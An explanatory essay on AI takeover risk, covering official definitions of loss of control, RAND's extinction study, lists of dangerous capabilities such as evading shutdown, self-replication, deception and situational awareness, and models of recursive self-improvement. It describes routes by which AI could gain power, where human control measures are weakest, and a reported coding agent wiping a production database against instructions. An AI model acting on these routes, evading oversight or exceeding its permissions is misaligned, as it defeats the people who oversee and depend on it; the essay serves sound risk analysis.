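# AI takeover risk: the capabilities it would require and the case for taking very unlikely catastrophes seriously

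## The claim that AI takeover is very unlikely but cannot be ruled out

AI takeover is a hypothetical outcome in which artificial intelligence systems gain decisive power over humanity's future against human wishes, and people cannot reverse it. The worry is about as old as computing, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a government-backed review of the science, traces it to mathematicians such as I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. In October 2023, the UK Government Office for Science wrote in *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* that there is not enough evidence to rule out that future AI could threaten humanity's existence, and that many experts think this very unlikely. These statements are compatible, but it is much less clear what anyone should do if both are true.

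### Takeover, loss of control and existential risk

Loss of control is broader than takeover. It covers any situation in which AI systems operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it; *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses almost the same wording. The *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes an active form from a passive one. In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, for instance by evading a shutdown. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions to systems too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, and eventually have no practical way to take the decisions back.

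The UK government's discussion paper *Frontier AI*, to which the Office's text is an annex, describes how the passive form could come about. Organisations hand work to AI because it is cheaper or does the job better, production comes to depend on it, and putting humans back in charge costs more and more. Many people might see this happening and still find it hard to stop, much as with climate change. The passive form also makes the active one easier, since a system that already runs a great deal has less control left to gain.

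A takeover can therefore begin with people voluntarily handing over power. It becomes a takeover when they want the power back and cannot get it. Human misuse of AI does not count as AI takeover. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) distinguishes a takeover by AI systems from a catastrophe in which the systems obey a few people, who then hold more power than anyone can be trusted with.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects. The philosopher Toby Ord's definition, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) quotes, refers to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The Office used a different definition in 2023, "human extinction or societal collapse", and the difference matters for takeover. Societies have collapsed before and others have replaced them, so a collapse might not be permanent. *How Could AI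 Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a takeover after which humans remain numerous and prosperous but have permanently lost any realistic means of influencing where civilisation goes. That outcome fits Ord's definition but does not seem to fit the Office's, because it involves neither extinction nor collapse.

Official definitions of loss of control also differ in breadth. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI counts any case in which humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Read literally, that includes events that have already happened. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding system that wiped a company's production database after its users had told it to change nothing. The users had failed to direct it reliably, but they had not lost control in any lasting sense. The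 episode would therefore not count under the International AI Safety Report's definition, which requires that there be no clear path to regaining control.

Stix and her co-authors at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research proposed three degrees of loss of control to sort such cases. In a review of 130 publications, they found 40 loss-of-control scenarios and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. They then rated each one for severity, meaning how many people it affects and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has started.

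- *Deviation* is harm or inconvenience that people can contain easily. The upper limit is about $1.4 billion of damage, an inflation-adjusted version of a threshold that US officials used in 2011 to mark a national-level event. The wiped database belongs here.
- *Bounded loss of control* is great damage that people can contain in the end, perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here. In one, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports slow to a crawl, and humans pull the systems offline and slowly recover.
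- *Strict loss of control* is maximally severe and permanent. The remaining four scenarios fall here, and all four end in human extinction.

The important distinction for takeover is between bounded loss of control, which people can recover and learn from, and strict loss of control, which they cannot undo. The chart behind this distinction is rougher than it looks, because Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, leaving no place for a moderately harmful but irreversible event. They also excluded human disempowerment as too uncertain, so their study does not cover a takeover that people survive. Since takeover is permanent by definition, it seems natural to class it as strict whether or not anyone dies, but that extends their scheme beyond the scenarios they examined. They note that loss of control may happen gradually, and that it may be hard to identify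 when it happens, especially in advance.

### The passage of October 2023

The Office prepared its text between April and September 2023 by doing desk research and talking to more than 50 experts. The acknowledgements list Geoffrey Hinton, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They also list academics outside the companies, including the philosopher Shannon Vallor, the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge and Jack Stilgoe of University College London, as well as officials from bodies such as the Ministry of Defence and the intelligence agency GCHQ. The UK government labelled the text "not a statement of government policy", and the Office added that it does not necessarily reflect the views of the individuals listed. Civil servants wrote it to summarise expert opinion, and they did not base it on a poll.

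The core of the Office's discussion of existential risk is in paragraphs 86 to 90, and the six paragraphs after them deal mainly with measurement and possible safeguards. The discussion is about "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The Office begins by saying that, because AI development is so hard to predict, there is "insufficient evidence to rule out" that highly capable future systems could pose an existential threat if they are misaligned or inadequately controlled. It defines a misaligned system as one that can pursue an objective in unintended ways, outside the limits its developers tried to build in or outside the moral norms of society more broadly.

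The claim that AI takeover cannot be ruled out is weak on its own, because the same is true of a great many things, and failing to rule something out reflects the state of knowledge at least as much as the danger. The next paragraph of the paper adds that many experts see a risk of "very low likelihood and few plausible routes to being realised". The Office did not give a probability, a time period or the number of experts who held this view. The executive summary uses the phrase "highly unlikely", which may not mean the same thing. Other experts objected that nobody can independently test hypothetical future capabilities, and that talking about them draws attention away from more immediate and certain harms.

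According to the Office, a model could pose such a threat only if it controlled at least some important systems, for example in finance or weaponry, whether people had handed over that control or the model had acquired it by itself. It would then need the ability to manipulate those systems while defeating the measures people had put in place against it. The harm could be indirect, for example if the AI's actions set off a war. It could come from a misaligned model pursuing a dangerous goal, such as gathering power, or it could be an unintended side effect.

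The Office then listed three pathways that researchers had proposed.

In the *misalignment* scenario, a highly autonomous, self-improving system pursues its goals in a way that harms human interests, and can avoid correction or shutdown. In the *single point of failure* scenario, competition leaves one company so far ahead that its model controls or underlies many key systems, which then fail in unexpected ways. In the *overreliance* scenario, people give AI increasing control over critical systems until they depend irreversibly on something they do not fully understand.

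Misalignment corresponds to active loss of control, and overreliance corresponds to passive loss of control. The single point of failure doesn't fit either category very well. If systems broke down everywhere at once, the result could be a catastrophe without any AI having gained power over anyone, so the passage covers more than takeover.

Last come five capabilities that the experts had highlighted:

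- agency and autonomy
- the ability to evade shutdown or human oversight, including by self-replication and by moving its own code between digital locations
- the ability to cooperate with other highly capable AI systems
- situational awareness, which might for instance lead a model to act differently in training than in deployment, so that its developers miss harmful characteristics
- self-improvement

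The Office wrote that these "could increase the likelihood" of an existential risk, a looser relation than necessity.

This passage alone may make the experts seem more united than they were. In the discussion paper, the UK government reported that many experts thought losing control was very unlikely, and that many saw it as a real possibility whose consequences could be permanent and catastrophic. The paper, which likewise does not represent government policy, adds a condition that the list of five leaves mostly implicit. To actively reduce human control, an AI system must be disposed to try, as well as capable of succeeding against countermeasures.

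### The argument in four claims

Nobody at the Office wrote this reasoning out as a formal argument. Put in order, and with the conclusion that people usually draw from it, it comes to four claims:

1. AI takeover requires certain capabilities.
2. People can find out whether AI systems have them.
3. The resulting probability of takeover is low.
4. The severity of takeover justifies action all the same.

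AI takeover would almost certainly require some capabilities, but Stix and colleagues found no consensus on which ones an AI system would need to cause a loss of control, how several of them might combine, or at what level they become dangerous. Overreliance makes the required capabilities even harder to determine, because people may hand an AI system power that it lacks the ability to take.

The Office itself doubted whether people could find out, and noted that there were no universally agreed metrics for these characteristics. Three years later there are more measurements, but they are still hard to interpret. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of eight relevant properties, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible" on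 that evidence, a phrase that describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. The main weakness they found was that no study gave strong grounds for expecting its results to hold in real deployment. The studies also covered systems available up to mid-2025. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly states that the evidence about component capabilities falls short of showing that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

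The claim that takeover is very unlikely needs more support than the two claims before it. The lack of a required capability today supports a low estimate for today, but a probability of takeover has to cover a future period in which systems will change. That probability also depends on the systems' dispositions and on how well countermeasures work. The *International AI Safety Report* attributes expert disagreement about active loss of control in the next several years to mixed evidence on the underlying factors.

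The claim about action does not appear in the five paragraphs. The closest statement is in the discussion paper, where the UK government made the modest demand that these risks be researched further "regardless of likelihood". The Office thought that understanding such risks could help people make good decisions early, but warned that focusing on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear near-term ones would be inefficient. How much the severity of the risks has to justify depends on the action, and a research budget is easier to defend than a halt to AI development.

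It is also possible to accept some of the four claims and reject others. Someone who thinks takeover is fairly probable rejects the third claim and finds the fourth easier to accept. Someone who distrusts the tests loses one of the main reasons to think the probability is low, but doesn't gain a reason to think it is high.

The fourth claim rests on simple arithmetic. Multiplying an event's likelihood (the chance that it happens within a given period) by its severity (how bad it would be) gives a rough measure of how much to worry about it. Suppose a warehouse owner faces a 1 in 100 chance each year of a fire that would cost £1 million, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flood that would cost £100 million. Both products are £10,000 a year, so by this measure the flood deserves as much attention as the fire, although the owner may well never see a flood. The measure doesn't account for the fact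 that the firm could recover from the fire but might not survive the flood.

With about eight billion people alive, a 1 in 1,000 chance of human extinction means eight million expected deaths among people alive today. Both the probability and the severity are disputed. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the figure falls to 80,000. Severity is uncertain too, at least for outcomes short of extinction. Stix and colleagues plotted extinction at roughly $550 trillion and thought its severity straightforward to calculate. They found no numerical definition in the literature for the wider category of existential catastrophe, and the harm from a takeover that leaves everyone alive has no obvious dollar value.

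## What makes a capability a prerequisite for takeover

The claim that AI takeover requires certain capabilities can mean that no takeover could happen without them, or only that they would make a takeover easier. For example, a burglar needs a tool to open a locked door but not to climb through an open window, so having the tool makes burglary more likely, but lacking it doesn't rule burglary out.

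### Necessary, contributing and sufficient capabilities

A takeover route is a sequence of events that ends with AI systems holding decisive power that people cannot take back. The relevant definitions, with everything else held fixed, are these:

- A capability is *necessary* if no route can succeed without it: P(takeover | capability absent) = 0.
- A capability is *contributing* if it makes takeover more likely but at least one route works without it: P(takeover | capability present) > P(takeover | capability absent) > 0.
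- A set of capabilities is *sufficient* if takeover follows whenever AI systems have the whole set: P(takeover | whole set present) = 1.

A capability is a prerequisite if a particular route to takeover requires it, so the same capability can be a prerequisite for one route but only helpful for takeover overall. The definition of each capability should also specify how strong it must be. Almost any chatbot can persuade somebody of something, but a route that depends on persuasion requires an AI that can persuade the people who matter on that route.

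By these definitions, the five capabilities on the UK's 2023 list are contributing ones, because the UK Government Office for Science claimed only that they could make an existential risk more likely. It described other things as necessary, such as a model's control over important systems. The Office did say that the misalignment pathway requires a system that can avoid correction or shutdown, but it didn't say this about the other two pathways, overreliance and a single point of failure. Evading shutdown is therefore a prerequisite for the misalignment pathway but only a contributing capability for existential risk overall.

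Popular summaries tend to omit this distinction. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), AI would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. This list reasonably describes what a system would need to fight people for control, but people could also lose control without a fight.

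Sufficient sets of conditions are harder to find in the literature. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) lists one for a catastrophe that unfolds within minutes to a couple of weeks. A superintelligent system must exist, have or quickly acquire the knowledge it needs, quickly turn that knowledge into control over decisive systems, and then quickly misuse that control. Most of these conditions concern knowledge, control and behaviour, so even in this scenario no amount of intelligence is sufficient by itself.

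### RAND's search for the requirements of extinction

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), researchers at RAND, an American think tank, tried to find capabilities that are strictly necessary for AI to cause human extinction, rather than for takeover. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, described the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. One convincing scenario would refute it. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of society as extinction.

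The team examined nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate heating of the planet.

The report's clearest finding was about nuclear weapons. It found no plausible way for AI to cause human extinction with them, whether governments built AI into nuclear decisions, AI deceived the people who make those decisions, or AI gained unauthorised control of the weapons. Vermeer wrote that even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors. The warheads could not irradiate all usable farmland, and the fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs.

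The RAND team was less sure about pathogens. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thought a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team still judged that a combination of pathogens could probably approach complete lethality. An AI would then have to reach communities that had isolated themselves, while the power supply and data centres it ran on were losing their human staff. According to the report, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team could not determine whether extinction was likely in this case and "cannot rule out the possibility".

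Heating the planet was the strongest challenge to the hypothesis. Ordinary climate change would leave people somewhere to live, but a few hundred megatons of much more potent greenhouse gases would not, and humans already produce more plastic than that every year. The paper called this a true extinction threat and a "potential falsification" of its hypothesis. But the gases would be deadly whoever made them, and the paper said it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in bringing the threat about, so the hypothesis is damaged but not clearly refuted.

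The team derived four requirements from the three cases. An AI would need the goal of causing extinction, control over the key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people while avoiding detection, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. Vermeer wrote that an AI lacking any one of these would fail. He also thought it plausible that someone could create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

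These requirements are less well supported than the word "necessary" suggests, since three cases cannot cover every possible route. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on the subject, argued in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would confine itself to the three methods RAND had picked.

The group's other objection, which matters more here, is that conquerors seldom kill everyone. The Netherlands, with nine million inhabitants, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or roughly one in every 8,000 Dutch people. An AI that gained control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any means and at any speed, or not at all.

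The comparison understates what taking control requires, because the Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country and could occupy it. Still, it seems right that takeover requires less than extinction. RAND's team was studying extinction, so its harder standard is reasonable, but two of its four requirements don't apply to takeover. An AI that rules over living people doesn't need the objective of killing them. It also doesn't need to survive without human maintainers, as long as it can get people to keep the power stations running.

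### Four lists compared

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) proposes another list, of nine dangerous capabilities for which developers should test their models. The 2026 International AI Safety Report lists seven capabilities relevant to loss of control and describes the list as non-exhaustive. One of the seven is theory of mind, the ability to infer what people believe and want.

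| Ability | UK Government (2023) | Shevlane and colleagues (2023) | International AI Safety Report (2026) | RAND extinction study (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting and planning independently | Agency and autonomy | Long-horizon planning | Agentic capabilities | – |
| Evading oversight or shutdown | Evading shutdown or oversight | – | Oversight evasion | Avoiding detection |
| Copying itself | Included under evading shutdown | Self-proliferation | Autonomous replication and adaptation | – |
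| Influencing people | – | Deception; persuasion and manipulation; political strategy | Deception; persuasion; theory of mind | Persuading or deceiving people |
| Using information about itself and its situation | Situational awareness | Situational awareness | Situational awareness | – |
| Working with other AI systems | Cooperation | – | – | – |
| Improving AI | Self-improvement | AI development | – | – |
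| Attacking or operating outside systems | – | Cyber-offence; weapons acquisition | – | Control of key physical systems |
| Running without human maintainers | – | – | – | Included |
| Having a harmful objective | – | – | – | Objective of causing extinction |
| Role claimed for the items | Raise the likelihood | Dangerous enough to test for | Relevant to loss of control | Necessary for extinction |

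No ability appears on all four lists, at least when sorted this way. Some of the differences come from the lists' different purposes. Shevlane and colleagues were also concerned with people misusing AI, which explains why their column includes weapons and hacking. RAND's omission of self-improvement is more informative, because the RAND team was looking for necessary capabilities and did not count self-improvement as one, even for causing extinction.

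The lists also consist almost entirely of things AI might do well. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) separates risks that arise from an AI system's competence from those that arise from its failures. An AI that runs a power grid badly can do great damage without being good at anything on the lists. Chin also points out that several agents can together cause harm that nobody can trace to any one of them, and tests of individual models could easily miss such harm.

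### Capability, propensity and environment

RAND's four requirements are not all capabilities. An objective is a matter of what a system tends to pursue, and control over physical systems depends partly on what people have connected it to. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report keeps these apart and treats loss of control as the product of three factors:

- *Capability* is what a system is able to do.
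- *Propensity* is its tendency to use its abilities in a given way, which may come from a flaw in training or from a person's instructions.
- *Deployment environment* is the job people give the system, together with its technical and institutional setting.

The environment has three important features. Criticality is the importance of the systems the AI deals with, such as energy grids or financial markets. Access covers the channels through which it can affect the world, such as an internet connection. Permissions are the actions people have authorised it to take, such as running code or making payments. The same model might answer customers' questions for one company and manage cloud servers for another. It would be equally skilled at copying itself in both jobs, but only the second company would have given it machines to copy itself onto.

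A capability test score is therefore limited evidence of what a model could or would do in practice. For example, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built RepliBench to test the skills that self-replication requires. AISI says that a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate itself in practice, or that it would try to without being told.

The chance of all three factors occurring together is higher than the product of their separate chances, because high capability makes a dangerous environment more likely. A system that is good at persuasion can talk its users into giving it more access, and Stix and colleagues warn that future systems may manipulate poorly informed users in this way. If each factor had a 1 in 10 chance, the chance of all three would be higher than the 1 in 1,000 it would be if the factors were independent.

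Stix and colleagues based their advice on the environment because they thought too little was known about capabilities and propensities. They describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could acquire, enough resources, permissions and capabilities to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment or what they call a pure malfunction, which involves no misaligned goal. So loss of control doesn't require a harmful propensity. Takeover is less likely without one, because a system that only malfunctions doesn't usually end up in control.

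### Looking for routes without each capability

A single plausible route without a capability is enough to show that it is not necessary. Most of the listed capabilities fail this test.

In the overreliance scenario, the system does not need to evade shutdown, because hospitals, payments and food deliveries would stop if anyone turned it off, so nobody does. It needs no escape plan and might not even have a tendency to resist shutdown. A takeover still requires something that prevents people from taking power back, but their dependence on the system can do this.

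Self-improvement is unnecessary if human researchers build the dangerous system themselves, although AI that speeds up research might get there sooner.

A model does not need situational awareness to behave well in training and differently afterwards, which was the Office's worry about that capability. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. The agent had learned the wrong goal, and nothing in training had exposed the mistake. A more dangerous system could have a similar flaw that developers discover only after they have given it power.

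Cooperation with other AI systems is unnecessary if one model controls enough by itself, as in the single point of failure scenario. Cooperation can also make up for a lack of other abilities, since many copies of a moderately capable model might divide up a job that would otherwise take one highly capable system.

Robots are missing from the UK list, but physical ability comes up in nearly every discussion of takeover. The Existential Risk Observatory criticised RAND for assuming that an AI spreading pathogens would need capable robots, when it could hire people or trick them into helping. The RAND passage reproduced in The Sociable does allow for either human assistance or robots, but sees a difficulty once few humans are left to help. A takeover that leaves people alive doesn't have this problem. In 2023 the UK Government Office for Science reported that some people thought future models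 would probably be effective at manipulating users into carrying out physical tasks. Robots may also become common for other reasons, and a separate RAND paper on robotics raises the possibility that millions of them could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI.

Autonomy comes closest to being necessary. A system that acts only when a person tells it to, and whose every action a person checks, holds no power of its own. But a low level of autonomy may be enough. A system fighting people for control would need to plan far ahead and recover from setbacks, but systems that each make routine decisions about loans, hiring or electricity could together come to run much of society without any of them planning beyond the next decision.

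There seems to be a trade-off between certainty and usefulness in choosing prerequisites. "AI systems must be able to gain decisive power and keep it" is certainly necessary, but only because it restates the definition of takeover, and nobody can turn it into a laboratory test. "The model must be able to copy itself to a new server" is easy to test but not necessary for takeover.

### Why substitution makes thresholds hard to set

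A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. Setting one is simple if takeover depends on a single ability with a known minimum, but much harder if one ability can substitute for another. Suppose that one route to takeover needs hacking and self-replication, another needs hacking and persuasion, and a third needs only that people hand over authority. Each route has prerequisites, but no capability is common to all three, so a rule that blocks hacking would close the first two routes and leave the third open.

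Running many copies of a model can also make up for a lack of skill. If a single attempt to break into a system succeeds with probability p, then the probability of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries will most likely fail every attempt in a test of 20 and look harmless, but a thousand copies making one attempt each would have about a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, because copies of a model share the same blind spots and early failures alert the defenders, so 63% is too high. The safe level of skill still depends on how many copies someone can run, which changes with the price of computing.

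The capabilities a model would need also depend on its permissions. A model doesn't need to be able to steal an administrator's password if its owner has already given it administrator access. A developer who sets a threshold before release would therefore have to guess what customers will later connect the model to. Regulators have a related problem because, according to the RAND paper on robotics, no straightforward rule limits risky combinations of capabilities without hindering innovation.

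These difficulties may explain why definitions of loss of control differ so much in how capable they assume the AI to be. Stix and colleagues found that some writers refer to superintelligence and others to systems more intelligent than humans, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". Russell's phrase is the safest because it doesn't specify how capable the AI must be.

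### Intelligence and power

All of the lists describe abilities of AI systems, and some critics think this focus is mistaken. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) distinguishes a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its environment, and argues that people can stop gains in capability from leading to gains in power. On this view, a very intelligent system without power poses little threat.

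Luuk makes a similar argument with a formula. Intelligence (I), knowledge (K) and control (C) each get a score from 0 to 1, where control means the set of actions a system is able and permitted to take. The system's impact is then

IKC + KC + C.

A system's impact is the sum C + KC + IKC, where I is intelligence, K is knowledge and C is control. The term C is what the system can do through authority alone, without understanding much. KC is what it can do by following known procedures, and IKC is what it can do by discovering new ones. Every term includes C, so a system with no control has no impact. A highly intelligent but confined system with I = 1, K = 0.5 and C = 0.1 scores 0.2. A system with the same knowledge but little intelligence and a great deal of authority (I = 0.1, C = 0.9) scores about 1.4.

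The formula illustrates the argument but isn't evidence for it. With knowledge and control fixed, raising intelligence from 0 to 1 increases the total from C + KC to C + 2KC, a gain of at most 50%. Anyone who thinks superintelligence would make an enormous difference will therefore reject the formula. Luuk calls it a minimal schematic and built it to fit several assumptions, including that knowledge limits what intelligence can achieve. Support for that assumption is partly historical. Archimedes was about as gifted as anyone who has ever lived, but he could not have discovered relativity because he lacked two thousand years of mathematics and observations.

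Luuk also simulated agents that make discoveries by testing hypotheses. An agent with intelligence β picks the best available hypothesis with probability β and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction r of the hypotheses is productive, each pick is productive with probability β + (1 − β)r. With r = 0.1, an agent with β = 0.9 picks a productive hypothesis 91% of the time and an agent with β = 0.1 does so 19% of the time, so the more intelligent agent advances almost five times as fast. As productive hypotheses become rarer, this advantage rises toward a limit of nine times (0.9/0.1).

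In this model, intelligence did not shorten the tests themselves. In a scenario representing physical experiments, where each test took 100 times as long, even an agent that always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time, compared with 9.4 in the digital scenario. In the digital scenario, adding steps that needed outside authorisation cut the more intelligent agent's advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

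Luuk does not offer this as a model of real AI systems, and the ceiling depends heavily on the chosen values. Comparing β = 0.9 with β = 0.0009 gives a ceiling of 1,000 instead of nine, and the simulation gives no basis for placing human scientists on the scale. The point about slow experiments seems more robust, but it applies much less to routes that rely on software or existing institutions than to those that need new physical technology.

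If authority counts for more than intelligence, a system of modest intelligence could be dangerous once people give it enough authority. Luuk accepts this and gives the example of leaders of ordinary ability who inherited an autocratic state and did enormous harm. Separating intelligence from power suggests that takeover by a highly intelligent but confined system is less likely, but also that takeover would require less ability where people hand over control.

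A capable system might also acquire power that nobody meant to give it. The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that an AI could steal money and use it to hire people, or shape people's beliefs so thoroughly that they never resist, but admits that this is speculative. Luuk answers that persuasion has to produce control over something decisive, and that institutions can make this difficult. If a critical action requires approval from several people, an identity check through a separate channel and a physical key, deceiving one employee is not enough to carry it out.

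Some critics think a superintelligent system would find a way around any such arrangement, because every complex system has a flaw somewhere. Luuk concedes that if this were true, safety through control would be futile and alignment would be the only protection left. But a system would have to find the flaw, get the information and access needed to exploit it, and act before anyone responded, and whether it could depends on the particular defences.

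The defences are weakest where everything is digital. Money and cloud servers can change hands at machine speed, with no physical step at which a person could intervene. Luuk also expects commercial pressure against approval steps, because they slow down the work that companies bought the AI to do.

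## Self-improvement as a route to the other capabilities

Self-improvement is the one capability on the UK's 2023 list that could produce the others. An AI system that cannot plan far ahead or evade oversight today might help build a successor that can. How much this adds to takeover risk depends mainly on how fast self-improvement could happen. The theory about its speed is decades old, but most of the evidence dates from 2026.

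### Assistance, automation and self-sustaining acceleration

In 1965 I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). He added that this machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

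The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised it. People now use it for at least three different things:

- *Assistance.* Researchers use AI to write code, run experiments or read papers, but make the important decisions themselves.
- *Automation under human direction.* AI systems carry out whole research tasks, possibly nearly all of them, while people set the goals and judge the results.
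- *Self-sustaining acceleration.* Progress keeps speeding up even if nobody adds more researchers or more computing power. This definition comes from Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

Good assumed that automating AI research would accelerate progress. It might not, because each improvement could be harder to find than the last. Progress could also accelerate before research is fully automated, if AI helps enough with the parts it can do.

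Self-improvement can run through a whole research organisation of AI agents, people, automated tests and data centres, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out. It doesn't require a program that rewrites its own code. The key question is whether each round of improvement makes the next one easier. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) offers a criterion: a system must help to produce a successor that can make a comparable further improvement with less work, and such gains must continue from one system to the next. A coding assistant that saves every engineer an hour a day, year after year, is useful but doesn't meet this criterion.

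### When the loop speeds up

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, Forethought, 2025) sets out the best-known model of the loop. It considers a case where AI can do all of the research and the number of chips stays fixed, so all progress has to come from better software. As the AI gets better at research, it finds improvements faster, but the easy improvements run out.

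In the model, a single number, r, measures the balance between these forces. It is how many times software performance doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, meaning all the research ever done on the problem. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1.

When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But each further doubling requires cumulative research effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so it takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. If r = 0.7, the doubled workforce has 2.69 times as much work to do, so the next doubling takes about 35% longer. If r = 1.4, it has 1.64 times as much work to do, so the next doubling takes about 18% less time.

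If the first doubling takes a year in both cases, the next few look like this:

| Doubling of software performance | Months if r = 0.7 | Months if r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Second | 16.2 | 9.8 |
| Third | 21.7 | 8.1 |
| Fourth | 29.3 | 6.6 |
| Fifth | 39.4 | 5.4 |
| Total for a 32-fold improvement | 119 | 42 |

If the pattern for r = 1.4 continued forever, there would be infinitely many doublings within about 67 months. That is impossible, so some limit would have to stop the process first, and the model doesn't predict at what point.

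The times in the table also depend on how long the first doubling takes. Eth and Davidson expect that soon after AI can do all the research, companies will be able to run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human ones. The first doubling might then take much less than a year. If it took a month, the 32-fold improvement would take three and a half months with r = 1.4 and just under ten months with r = 0.7. Both would be extremely fast by ordinary standards, but progress would still be accelerating only with r = 1.4.

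Eth and Davidson estimated r by comparing how fast AI software had improved with how fast the number of researchers had grown. Software had probably improved faster, which suggests that r is above 1. This evidence is indirect because computing power was also growing. If some of the software progress depended on larger experiments, the gains attributed to researchers came partly from chips, and r would be lower once the supply of chips stopped growing.

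Experiments are the most obvious weak point in the loop. AI researchers still have to test their ideas for better training methods, and adding researchers doesn't add chips to run the tests on. Suppose that research output depends equally on the number of researchers and on the computing power for experiments, so that doubling only the researchers multiplies output by √2, or about 1.41. With r = 1.4, each doubling of software still takes 1.64 times as much work as the last, but research is only 1.41 times as fast. Progress therefore slows down, with each doubling taking about 16% longer than the one before.

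More generally, if each doubling of software multiplies the pace of research by 2^a, progress accelerates only if r × a is greater than 1. In this example, a is 0.5 and r × a is 0.7.

Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. If a new algorithm reaches the same result with half the computing power, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, and *a* moves back towards 1. Training a new model can take months, but they argue that more efficient algorithms could shorten that too. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, or whether the important discoveries only appear at the scale of the largest models.

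Cunningham and colleagues built a more general version of the model. They use elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that results from a 1% change in another. Let A be the efficiency of AI algorithms, Ȧ the rate at which A improves, and C the capabilities of AI systems. Progress in algorithms accelerates by itself if

ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1.

The first term is the effect of past progress on further progress, which is smaller when ideas get harder to find. The product represents the feedback loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI improves the algorithms faster. Because these two effects are multiplied, a weakness in either one weakens the whole loop. More capable AI may not speed up research much if it lacks the judgement to choose good research questions, or if there aren't enough chips for experiments. A shortage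 of good data could also limit how much AI's capabilities gain from better algorithms.

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues tentatively estimated how close AI research is to self-sustaining acceleration. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Each extra point on the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15% for the acceleration to sustain itself. They roughly estimated the actual increase at about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, productivity would grow by a factor of about 2.4 at 9% per point, compared with about 4 at 15%. But the 9% comes from reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, which are not very reliable, and they think the true figure has been rising.

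### Thorstad's critique

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He thinks such a strong claim needs strong evidence, and that its defenders have mostly offered loose arguments for a kind of growth that is rare and hard to sustain.

One of Thorstad's objections is that good ideas become harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and other economists found that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, took about 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Thorstad also argues that progress depends on whichever essential step is hardest to speed up, and that physical resources limit it too. Finally, he argues that large improvements in the inputs often bring much smaller improvements in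 performance. Computing power has grown exponentially for decades, while ability at tasks such as chess has grown roughly linearly.

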